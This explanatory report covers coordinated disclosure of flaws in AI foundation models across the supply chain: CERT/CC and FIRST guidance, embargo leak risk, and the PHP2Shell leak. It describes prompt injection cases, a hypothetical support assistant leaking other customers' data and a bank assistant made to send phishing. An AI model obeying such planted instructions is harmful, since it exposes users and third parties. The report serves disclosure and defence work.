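# Whom to Notify When a Flaw in an AI Model Affects the Products Built on It

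## The parties to an AI product and what disclosure asks of them

Few organisations that sell AI products train the models inside them. Most rent access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another organisation, and add their own instructions, data and software. A weakness in the model can therefore appear in products whose makers have never seen its inner workings. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security, a researcher who finds a weakness tells those who can act on it before the public learns of it. In the simplest case, one company writes the software and other people install it. AI products usually involve more parties, as does much modern software.

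*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many actors are downstream of a large model provider. The team started from 36 model providers, searched public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 actors, mostly companies. They call an actor upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Counting only supply relationships, 924 actors were within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI. Among companies with ties involving models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85% of the relationships. Starting the search from the big providers makes them look central, as the team acknowledges. The search will also miss much of the bottom of the chain, because small firms that buy model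 access with a company card don't announce it publicly.

### From the model to the people it can harm

Suppose a software firm with a dozen employees sells a customer-support assistant to online shops. The firm rents a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by the model's provider or a cloud company. Each time a shopper asks a question, the assistant sends it to the model along with the firm's instructions and any order records and documents that look relevant. A researcher testing the assistant finds that a document containing hidden instructions makes it reveal other customers' data. This is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should use only as information.

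The imaginary firm's problem is a real one. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, offers an assistant that answers questions about people's transactions. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that text a stranger attached to a payment could make the assistant deliver convincing phishing messages. They write for Blue41, the security firm that did the testing, and warn that other financial institutions with similar assistants face the same problem.

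The model provider, at the top of the chain, trains the model and can alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A provider that runs its own servers handles requests from many products and could in principle notice the same trick working across them. However, it knows very little about any single product. For example, it sees an order record only as text and usually cannot tell whether the record belongs to the shopper who asked. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the provider does not see the traffic on other people's machines and cannot recall copies already in use.

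The support firm may never deal with the provider. Cloud companies resell access to other organisations' models, and Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A reseller knows who its customers are, so it can help a warning reach them. It may also see what they send. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted nearly two million traceable fake secrets in prompts, and *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that resellers had logged prompts.

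The next party is the application deployer, here the support firm. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and sets the tool permissions, which determine what databases and functions the assistant can use. It knows its own product well but knows very little about the model. It also sees only some of the instructions the model receives. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own prompts and sees only those. The firm cannot easily replace a bad model either, because applications come to depend on one model's quirks, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that moving them elsewhere may be costly.

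The shop that installs the assistant sees a settings page and a bill. It may not know which model the assistant uses, or that a separate model provider exists. Its shoppers, the end users, see a chat window on the shop's site. If something goes wrong, they will presumably complain to the shop.

The leak can also expose the details of people who never open the chat window, such as someone who once received a present from the shop and whose name and address are in its order records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls such people "recipients", meaning those who experience an AI system's action without any part in producing it. The European standards body ETSI devotes one principle of its 2025 specification on AI security to communication with "End-users and Affected Entities". It can be hard to say who these people are. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) asks whether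 someone who finds that a model can be induced to repeat its training data should tell the model's maker, the owner of the data, the people whom the data describe, or some combination. Their interests may conflict. The person who received the present might want to know immediately, while the shop would much rather wait until it has closed the leak.

The power to do something about the leak is spread just as unevenly as the knowledge of it.

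| Party | What it can change | What the leak can cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights; filters on its own servers; which versions it offers | Some reputation, perhaps some customers |
| Cloud reseller | Customers' access to the model; any filters it adds itself | Usually little |
| Application deployer (the support firm) | System prompt, tool permissions, product features, choice of model | Contracts with shops, the cost of repair, possible legal claims |
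| Business that installs the product (the shop) | Which records it connects; whether the assistant stays on its site | Its customers' trust, their complaints, possible legal claims |
| End users (the shoppers) | Their own conduct: whether they use the assistant and what they type | Exposure of their personal data |
| Outsiders (people named in the records) | Nothing in the product | The same exposure, often without knowing that the assistant exists |

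The leak has two causes, and a different party is responsible for each. The first is that the model tends to obey instructions it finds in documents. The provider can train against this or try to filter such instructions out. The second is that the assistant could fetch other customers' orders. The support firm can remove that access without changing the model, and a hidden instruction could then no longer make the assistant reveal those orders. But the model would still tend to obey hidden instructions in this product, and possibly in every other product built on it. The researcher cannot tell from a chat window how much each cause contributes, though tests that change one part at a time can help.

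*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) opens with a customer-service chatbot much like this one. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the user's preferences shape it further. Each party can generally see and control only what it manages, so typically nobody can observe all the parts and their interactions. Some harms come from a combination of parts, and checking each part alone would miss them. Open weights help only partly, because the software around an open model can remain closed.

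Real organisations often hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains models and runs its own chatbot on them. Under an ETSI standard that AI News describes, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model (trains it further on the firm's own data) to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator. Such a firm can repair more than the support firm can, and a researcher would ask different things of it.

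### The vocabulary of disclosure

AI researchers have broadened some of the terms used in disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition is deliberately broad, so a support assistant that gives dangerous advice about a faulty heater has a flaw even if nobody has attacked it. A vulnerability is a flaw that allows the violation of a security policy, such as the rule that one customer must not read another's orders. The hidden-instruction leak is therefore both a flaw and a vulnerability. If somebody has already used it to read strangers' orders, there has also been an incident, which the paper defines as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

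A fix removes a flaw, while a mitigation lowers the chance that someone will exploit it or the harm if they do. The same change can be either, depending on the flaw. Cutting off the assistant's access to other people's orders fixes the leak but only mitigates the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents.

Much of the standard guidance on who should do what comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC published *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as a report in 2017 and now maintains it as a website. The guide describes coordinated disclosure as gathering information from those who find vulnerabilities, coordinating how the relevant parties share it, and then disclosing the vulnerabilities and their mitigations to various audiences, including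 the public.

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the work of disclosure among five roles. A finder discovers the vulnerability, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which made or maintains the product. A coordinator may help the parties act together. A deployer is whoever must install a patch or take other remedial action. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* adds that the international standards on disclosure call this party the "user". In writing about AI, "deployer" usually means the organisation that puts someone else's model to a particular use. The support firm is a deployer of the model in both senses. It is also the vendor of the assistant, and the shop is a deployer of that assistant in CERT/CC's sense.

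These labels affect who hears what, and when. In CERT/CC's outline of the process, the vendor receives the report, checks it and prepares a patch. The deployer has no part in those stages. It receives the public notice, decides how urgent the fix is and applies it, although CERT/CC allows for the reporter to inform deployers directly in some cases. A researcher who sees the support firm as a vendor would therefore write to it at the start, while one who sees it only as the model provider's customer might leave it to wait for an announcement.

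While the vendor prepares a patch, the parties often keep quiet under an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* define this as an informal agreement not to publish until some future time. It is not a contract, and anyone may decline it or leave. CERT/CC wants an embargo to have a definite end, usually a few days to a few months away, and to include as few people as the problem allows, because larger or longer embargoes are more likely to fail. Telling another party does not count as publication if that party accepts the terms. A researcher could therefore tell the support firm and the provider together without making the leak public, but doing the same with thousands of firms would be hard.

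The period of silence usually ends with an advisory, a notice about the vulnerability and what to do about it. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, describes an advisory as an "announcement or bulletin that serves to inform". Many advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, the vulnerability's number in a shared public catalogue, so that people reading different notices can tell that they concern the same problem. But CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that public disclosure is less common for faults in websites and cloud services, where the operator can make the repair in place. A hosted model is such a service, so its provider could change it without the support firm receiving any notice.

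### What to do, and whom to tell

CERT/CC lists doing nothing as a finder's first option, which newcomers may not expect. This can be reasonable, for example when a product has reached the end of its life. For finders who do act, CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the process to two questions: how to act on what one knows, and which other people need to hear it. The participants keep returning to both until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to inform. Both questions involve timing, which CERT/CC says is among the things people in security disagree about most, along with how much detail to release and to whom.

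The questions are easiest to answer when it is obvious who can repair the cause. It was not obvious when CERT/CC published a notice that classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, can be deliberately deceived if they were trained by gradient descent, a very common method of adjusting a model step by step. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not repair products already in use. The developers of the affected products could perhaps act, but no one knew who they were. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional approach, which treats a product's vendor as the party best suited to fix it, may not work for at least some AI problems.

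The support assistant has identifiable vendors, though the researcher may have trouble identifying them all. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that people reach the same model through many products, and that to repair a flaw effectively they need to know the model, its version, the route of access and the location. A shopper's chat window may show none of these, but the support firm could supply most of them, so it is useful to contact the firm early. Early contact also matters because neither the shop nor the support firm can respond to a flaw it has not heard about. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that poor communication between organisations lets a flaw in a model update cascade to countless components downstream.

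The people harmed by a flaw are often not the people who can fix its cause. If the researcher tells only the support firm, the firm may close off the order records within a day, but other products on the same model will remain exposed. If the researcher tells only the provider, which can fix the model for everyone, the shop may keep running a leaking assistant until the provider acts. If the shop and its customers knew, the shop could switch the assistant off at once and customers could stop using it. But a warning that reaches all of them will probably also reach attackers, and some of the deployers who read it will have no fix to apply.

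## What CERT/CC and FIRST advise when many vendors share a flaw

Software companies have faced this difficulty for decades, because most of their products contain code that someone else wrote. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* sorts cases by who has to write the fix. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component, and one vendor, usually the component's maker, writes a fix for all of them. In a horizontal supply chain, several vendors have the same flaw in their own code, so each has to write its own fix. Vertical chains are more common and easier to coordinate.

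### When one vendor can write the fix

In CERT/CC's typical vertical case, a researcher finds a vulnerability in a product and reports it to the vendor. The vendor traces the fault to a library, a package of code that it uses but did not write, and passes the report to the library's developer. The developer writes a fix and releases it through the library's usual distribution channel. The vendor and every other vendor that uses the library then build the fix into their products. Finally, they all publish notices, and the people who run the products install the updates.

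The researcher in this example contacted a company that could not write the fix. That did little harm, because the company knew where the library came from. The delay further down the supply chain is harder to avoid. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases for Microsoft's SQL database software and Oracle's Outside In, and finds that large groups of users often stay exposed while they wait for their own vendor's update.

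Sometimes a fix has to pass through several companies in turn. CERT/CC's example is the Android phone market in about 2015. The developer of a library would fix a flaw, and Google would add the fix to Android. The phone's manufacturer would then update its own customised version, and the mobile network would customise and test that version again before the phone's owner received it. Each extra step lowers the chance that the fix arrives in good time, or at all. As an illustration, if each of the four handovers were prompt nine times out of ten, only about two-thirds of fixes would reach the phone without delay.

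A downstream vendor can also miss a fix because nobody has labelled it as a security fix. FIRST gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers corrected a fault in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Vendors that had adopted the whole June release were safe eleven months before those that copied only the labelled security fixes. FIRST therefore advises downstream vendors to keep up with the releases their suppliers recommend.

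### When every vendor needs its own fix

Horizontal cases often start with a mistake in a shared design. If the mistake is in a protocol's specification or reference implementation, usually every product that supports the feature needs repair, because vendors test their products against these. In 2002 a test suite from Finnish researchers exposed vulnerabilities in many vendors' handling of SNMP, a protocol for monitoring and managing network equipment. CERT/CC still counts this among the most complex cases it has coordinated. Trojan Source, a 2021 flaw that affected the compilers of many programming languages, also required separate fixes from many organisations.

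Developers can also make the same mistake separately. Many Android apps failed to check properly that they were connected to the right server, so an attacker on the network could intercept their encrypted traffic. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 such apps and coordinated with thousands of vendors. Its spot checks suggested that developers' separate mistakes explained part of the problem. Such mistakes can spread through copied code examples or tutorials that turn off security features to keep the lesson simple.

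A researcher has no single origin to which to report such a flaw, and a vendor that fixes its own product may never tell its competitors. FIRST describes two cases in which a wider response took many years. A flaw in the way web servers pass requests to programs, now called httpoxy, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered repeatedly. A broad investigation came only in 2016, after attackers had used the flaw, and produced 14 CVE identifiers. In the other case, one program for looking up internet addresses had a defence against a weakness in the underlying protocol in 1999, but many of its peers adopted the defence only in 2008, when somebody demonstrated a practical attack. FIRST suggests that vendors may not know which of their peers are affected, or may keep quiet for competitive advantage.

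Timing also matters more in these cases. FIRST warns that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products. Each vendor may also have its own chain of downstream customers, who cannot start work on their fixes until the vendor has finished its own.

### Advice for common problems

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers cases that depart from the usual disclosure process. CERT/CC advises component makers that know their downstream vendors to set up a way to reach them in advance, because improvising one during a case is slow and error-prone. The maker may then extend the embargo so that these vendors can build in the fix before publication.

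This does not work if the maker does not know who the vendors are. Publishing the flaw is then a way to find them. Some vendors will be surprised, but they can contact the maker, who will have their details next time. If many users, or especially important ones, depend on unknown vendors, CERT/CC sees that as a reason for a shorter embargo and more publicity. A longer embargo would not help those vendors prepare, because nobody would tell them about the flaw until it ended.

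When a case involves too many vendors, CERT/CC recommends bringing in a coordinator and considering a shorter embargo. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), a report from CERT/CC's parent institute, proposes a protocol for multi-party disclosure that allows an embargo to end once a sufficient group of vendors has fixes ready, without waiting for the slowest. The report gives no formula for "sufficient" but suggests considering the market share of the vendors that are ready, how fixes reach the people who must install them, and any danger to public safety or critical infrastructure.

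A vendor may also read the report and decline to act. In CERT/CC's view, the researcher's implied obligation to coordinate with that vendor then ends, and the researcher may publish or go to a coordinator. If the vendor is silent instead, CERT/CC treats it as unresponsive once at least two weeks have passed without an answer and any agreed publication date has passed. If no date was agreed, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. Even then, CERT/CC suggests sending the vendor a copy a few days before publication. This advice offers much less guidance on the researcher's obligations to other companies that use the vendor's component, which may not know that a report exists. A coordinator could contact them before publication, whereas immediate publication would inform them and attackers at the same time.

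CERT/CC thinks it should rarely matter whether a report falls within the scope of a vendor's reporting programme. If the vendor can fix the vulnerability, it should proceed as though the report were in scope. If it can't, perhaps because the fault is in a library, it can send the researcher to the library's developer or contact the developer itself. It can pass a report of leaked data to the people who handle security incidents, and an ordinary bug to the programmers.

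Coordination is harder when vendors have incompatible disclosure policies. Suppose a group has agreed to publish in three weeks, but another affected vendor always publishes within seven days of learning about a vulnerability. CERT/CC lists three options: shorten the embargo for everyone, tell the fast vendor later, or leave it out until publication. It considers the last option nearly always the worst. Householder uses the same example and suggests telling the fast vendor after two weeks, so that its seven days end with the embargo. The vendor then gets one week to prepare instead of three, which is a real disadvantage if its fix is difficult.

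Householder recommends telling a vendor early even if it wants more time than the others. When a researcher offers 90 days and a vendor wants 30, both have in effect agreed to the first 30. They should accept those 30 days and keep negotiating the rest, because rejecting the shorter proposal may leave them with no embargo at all.

### FIRST's principles and scenarios

FIRST wrote its guidelines with a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, because earlier standards mostly assumed one researcher and one vendor. It gives six principles:

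1. Establish a strong foundation of processes and relationships.
2. Maintain clear and consistent communications.
3. Build and maintain trust.
4. Minimise exposure for stakeholders.
5. Respond quickly to early disclosure.
6. Use coordinators when appropriate.

These are hard to disagree with, and the scenarios from which FIRST derived them are more informative.

| Scenario | Main advice |
|---|---|
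| 0. There is no vulnerability | No coordination needed |
| 1. A vulnerable product has no users | Fix it before release; coordinate if similar products may share the flaw or if it is a new type of weakness |
| 2. The parties coordinate before disclosure | Report to the vendor; vendors inform those above and below them, then publish advisories; users install the fix |
| 3. Someone gives limited public notice before a fix is out | Name the product, the worst possible effect and the place to look for details, but give no hints about how to exploit the flaw |
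| 4. Details or attacks become public before the vendor knows | Publish mitigations and speed up the fix |

FIRST lists eight ways scenario 2 can go wrong. The researcher, a vendor or a coordinator may publish too soon. A vendor may never produce a fix, or users may not install it. Suppliers may not talk to their customers, or competitors to each other. The researcher may also report a shared flaw to only one vendor. FIRST explains that a researcher cannot see everyone who uses an open-source library, and sometimes reports to a downstream vendor because the library's developers did not answer. The vendor can then pass the report upstream, or either the vendor or the researcher can take it to a coordinator.

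Scenario 3 is common when so many vendors are affected that secrecy is difficult. On April 28, 2016, the OpenSSL team announced that it would release fixes for several serious defects on May 3. Users and downstream vendors had five days to find out where they used OpenSSL and decide who would install the update. Deployers gain more from this scenario than from an ordinary embargo because they can prepare without joining a confidential group.

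### The order of events

The events in a vulnerability's disclosure can happen in many orders, some better than others. Householder's protocol includes a model that Householder and Jonathan Spring developed in 2021 to compare these orders, based on six events in the life of a vulnerability.

| Event | What must come first |
|---|---|
| The vendor becomes aware | Nothing |
| A fix is ready | The vendor is aware |
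| The fix is deployed | A fix is ready |
| The public becomes aware | Nothing, but the model assumes that the vendor then knows too |
| An exploit becomes public | Nothing, but it immediately makes the public aware |
| Someone observes attacks | Nothing |

Six events that may or may not have happened would give 64 combinations. However, a vendor cannot prepare a fix for a vulnerability it has never heard of, or deploy a fix that does not exist. The first three events therefore have only four possible combinations instead of eight. Multiplying these by the eight combinations of the other three events gives 32 possible states.

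The model's six events form 15 pairs. Cause and effect settles the order within three of them, and Householder gives a preferred order for each of the other 12. Ideally, the vendor deploys a fix before the public learns of the vulnerability, but this requires a vendor that can update its customers' systems without their help, as the operator of an online service often can. If customers have to install the fix themselves, somebody must tell them, so the best realistic outcome is that the fix is ready before the public becomes aware. The worst failure is an attack before the vendor knows about the vulnerability.

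Householder justifies preferring a fix before publicity partly by saying that deployers "can take no action until a fix is ready". This seems too strong, because a deployer can often switch off a feature or take a system offline. FIRST encourages vendors to offer workarounds even if they make a product work less well, and CERT/CC notes in its troubleshooting advice that even a bare acknowledgement from the vendor can help deployers adjust their response. How much deployers gain from an early warning therefore depends on what they can do without a fix, and the model has no event for deployers taking such steps.

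The full Vultron protocol combines this model with a process for tracking what each participant has done with the report and another for negotiating the embargo. Under the protocol, participants should include all known vendors of affected software and may include coordinators and, "when necessary and appropriate", others. Householder mentions deployers, outside experts and government agencies as examples from past cases.

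### Why large embargoes fail

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of parties in an embargo. For example, if each party independently has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Parties | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

If each party has a 2% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not at 35 parties. The risk also grows with time. If the 2% were a monthly risk, 20 parties would have about a 70% chance of a leak within three months.

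The 2% figure is invented, and real parties differ. They also influence each other, because participants have less reason to stay silent once a rumour is circulating. An embargo can also fail without a leak, because an outsider may find the same vulnerability. The arithmetic also leaves out the work of keeping everyone informed. CERT/CC warns that direct contact between all the parties does not scale well. Twenty parties form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

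### The PHP leak of October 2026

A recent embargo on two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, involved close to 100 vendors. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both flaws as critical and says that, under the right conditions, someone without a login could run code on a server.

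*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation had already found one of them in 2024, but that work then stalled for months. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the engineers knew of no way to use the flaw to run code. They also worried that a fix would break existing software or require changes to many outside extensions, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The difficulty of coordinating a vertical chain thus delayed the fix itself, before the project had anything to send downstream.

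Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, recounts that Calif, an outside security firm, audited PHP under an OpenAI programme and asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the security advisory was opened on August 27 and the fix was last changed on October 18. The fix touched 390 files.

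The embargo was due to end on Thursday, October 22, but it broke two days earlier. An anonymous post described the flaws, and screenshots of it spread after it was removed. A picture of an exploit tool called PHP2Shell also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and gave their CVE numbers. PHP moved its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21.

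Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software, did not wait for that either. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that it published fixed builds at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours early, while other distributors were still packaging theirs. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had been probing the flaws and trying to exploit them, but that nobody had confirmed a success. Barnes agrees with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

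Attackers certainly made attempts. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first to October 17, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. But CERT/CC's guidance makes the argument about whether attacks succeeded less important than both sides supposed. Householder's protocol ends an embargo as soon as information about the vulnerability becomes public, and watchTowr had published the CVE numbers the day before. Lorenc could have relied on that publication alone. The best argument against Chainguard is that the public still had few accurate details on October 20, and a fixed build can show a skilled attacker what has changed. The guidance does not distinguish between publishing CVE numbers and revealing technical details, although the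 difference mattered in this case.

It mattered to defenders too. According to Daubois, the leak conveyed the severity correctly, but the most repeated advice was to change a setting that helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that the official advisory put first for the other flaw. InfoQ reports that on release day, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

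The outcome was less bad than many had feared. SC Media UK's headline after the release was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle that question, because the rush to patch and disconnect servers may have prevented them.

The illustration above would give an 87% chance of a leak with close to 100 parties, and the secret did leak. But one case is weak evidence of the true rate. If each party had only a 0.5% chance of leaking, there would still be about a 39% chance of a leak among a hundred parties. The embargo wasn't a complete failure, because the secret held for nearly eight weeks after the advisory opened, long enough for PHP to finish a fix and release it within about a day of the leak.

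Lorenc says that on October 16 one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and that the company found the same issue that night with its own tools and an AI model, using a basic prompt. FIRST's limited public notice depends on being able to name a product without helping attackers. If a product's name is now enough to guide a successful search, that notice is riskier than it was in 2016 and should probably come only shortly before the fix.

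### The fairness of early notice

Only the vendors included in the PHP embargo had time to prepare. CERT/CC acknowledges the objection to giving just some affected vendors advance notice. Those vendors' customers may have a fix on the day of publication, while other vendors' customers have none and face attackers who have just learned of the flaw. The vendors left out are also likely to be small, since a component's maker is more likely to know its large customers, so a small firm could reasonably complain that the process protects its biggest competitors first.

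CERT/CC advises giving all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible. It also admits that a coordinator can hardly be fair in practice, because someone will almost certainly miss a downstream vendor, or vendors with finished fixes will have to wait for slower ones while their own customers remain exposed. It recommends permanent contact channels, coordinators and short embargoes, as it does for large cases generally. Contact channels help only with vendors that someone can find, and CERT/CC cites field research in which even the operators of vulnerable websites were hard to reach.

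Notifying "all affected vendors" also conflicts with CERT/CC's advice to keep embargoes small. If five large vendors serve 90% of a library's users and 500 small ones serve the rest, an embargo among the five would leak about 10% of the time, at the 2% per-vendor rate used above. An embargo among all 505 would almost certainly leak, perhaps before anyone had a fix, and expose the small vendors' customers along with everyone else's. Selective notice is unfair to the 500, but in this example equal notice would probably leave them no safer. A short embargo limits how long they are at a disadvantage.

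Most deployers are not told about a flaw during the embargo. Some vendors' policies forbid telling anyone who cannot help write the fix. CERT/CC, as a coordinator, considers such policies acceptable in straightforward cases but inadequate when a vulnerability affects many industries or threatens critical infrastructure or public safety. A power company might therefore get an early warning about software it runs, while a small online shop running the same software would normally have to wait for the public advisory.

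## How that advice fits a model that other products are built on

How well the software guidance fits an AI model depends on where the flaw is. The guidance mostly assumes that somebody can write a proper fix and that everyone else has to wait for it. Either assumption may be wrong for an AI model, because the provider's fix may only make an attack less likely to work, and a firm that can't change the model may still be able to make its own product safe in an afternoon.

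| Where the flaw is | Who can fix it | Who can only mitigate it | Who is hard to find | Nearest software case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider | Resellers, deployers and the businesses that install their products | Deployers that buy through resellers; the deployers' own customers | Vertical chain |
| An open-weight model | The provider, for new releases; whoever fine-tuned a copy, for that copy | Anyone who runs a copy | Most of the people who run copies or descendants | Vertical chain without a customer list |
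| Several rival models | Each provider, for its own model | Every deployer | Providers whose models nobody has tested, and their deployers | Horizontal chain |
| The deployer's connections to data and tools | The deployer | The business that installs the product; sometimes the provider | Other deployers that made the same mistake | Ordinary report to one vendor |

### A flaw in a hosted model

A hosted model should be easier to repair than a software library. When the provider changes the model on its own servers, every product that calls it gets the change at once, without the handovers that delayed Android fixes. The provider could also write to its direct customers within a day, because it has a list of the accounts it bills, which the developer of a free library usually lacks. A deployer that buys access through a reseller would hear about the flaw only if the reseller passed the message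 on, and the shops that use the support firm's assistant would depend on that firm to tell them.

The advantage shrinks if deployers have pinned a version, meaning that they have chosen to stay on one release of the model, often for good reasons. The support firm may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one release, and the next might format its answers differently or refuse to answer questions about refunds. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* warns that AI systems may be hard to update if they depend on a specific version of a component, such as another company's model. The provider may be able to put a filter in front of both old and new releases, but new weights protect only the deployers that move to them. A deployer that has pinned a version is in much the same position as the owner of an old Android phone, except that the deployer can decide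 when to update.

It may also be unclear what the update has achieved. CERT/CC finds that its conversations with AI developers have not settled what "fixing" a vulnerability means. A programmer can add a missing check to ordinary code and show that the fault has gone. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that repairing a model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that models have no sharp line between an exploited state and a safe one.

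If a provider retrains a model and cuts a hidden instruction's success rate from 40% to 2%, an attacker who plants fifty documents containing the instruction still has a 64% chance that at least one will work, assuming the attempts are independent. Partial repairs are also hard to check. If an attack still works one time in twenty, a researcher who tries it twenty times has about a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time and wrongly concluding that the problem is gone.

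The researcher may not know which model produced an answer. Cattell and colleagues note that hosted services rarely show users a version number, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the provider has fixed it. They propose storing the examples from each accepted report and rerunning them automatically, in case a later version brings the problem back. This would catch some recurring problems, but a model that passes the old examples may still fail on a reworded one.

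Finally, the provider may not act. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. It reports that these developers listen, but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables and do not guarantee any action. A deployer may therefore be waiting for a fix that the provider has not scheduled.

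### A flaw in an open-weight model

The provider of an open-weight model is also at the top of a vertical chain, but it knows little about who is below it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) is a thought experiment by a team that included CERT/CC analysts. It discusses a T-shirt pattern, designed by researchers, that made two popular person-detection models miss the wearer. The creators of one of these models had released it first for MATLAB, a programming environment, and then for Python, and its success led to several more implementations. Spring and colleagues found no list of the vendors that used either model or its derivatives, so there was no easy way to notify them.

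A fix to a model is also harder to pass on than a library patch. The provider can publish new weights, but a firm that fine-tuned the old ones will usually have to repeat that work on the new ones and test the result. The firm may not know whether it needs to. CERT/CC compares models to blocks of compiled code that developers include in a product but cannot inspect. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that a vulnerability may exist in one user's adapted model and not in another's, even if both started from the same base.

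Even an inherited flaw may not matter in the new product. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, observe that developers have fine-tuned the open-weight Llama models for medical use, which is very different from general conversation. Their example is an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green, which is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout recognising apples. The provider can't judge the danger for products it doesn't know about, so each deployer has to judge it.

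CERT/CC's advice for unknown vendors, to publish soon and publicise the notice widely, seems right here. But attackers can also download the weights and practise unobserved, so a notice that includes a working attack would help them a good deal. Describing a mitigation would be more useful to deployers, most of whom can't retrain the model.

Better records would make deployers easier to reach. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that label each report, for example with "Llama 3.3", and send it to everyone who subscribes to that label. A deployer could then receive a warning without the provider learning its name. An attacker could presumably subscribe too, so this would suit public advisories better than confidential ones. Bieringer and colleagues recommend exact version numbers and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software in a product.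 These would help only if the deployer had recorded them before the flaw appeared.

### A flaw that rival models share

Bieringer and colleagues argue that most weaknesses in AI don't depend on the particular model. A hidden instruction that works on one provider's model is therefore worth testing on other providers' models. A shared weakness resembles CERT/CC's horizontal cases, such as the SNMP flaws of 2002.

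The AI case is easier in one respect, because leading hosted models have few providers and a coordinator could tell all of them with a much smaller risk of a leak than in the PHP embargo. However, people who report flaws seldom start by considering all of these providers. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute, explains that someone who spots a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" for the same weakness.

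Deciding when to end the embargo is harder. The SNMP vendors could each finish a fix, and Householder's protocol ends an embargo when enough vendors have one ready. That might never happen if no model provider knows how to remove the weakness completely. Spring and colleagues expected a CVE identifier for this kind of flaw to remain open for an unknown length of time. An embargo among model providers therefore needs a fixed end date, and the providers should use the time to prepare mitigations that their deployers can apply.

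It is also unclear how many identifiers such a flaw should have. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined, a shared design gets one identifier if there is no secure way to use it. If there is a secure way, each product that fails to follow it gets its own. They concluded that the flaw in CERT/CC's notice about gradient descent should get a single identifier under these rules, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by that method. If the same is true of hidden instructions, one identifier would cover almost every language model on the market. The support firm would learn very little from it, since it would also apply to almost any model the firm might switch to.

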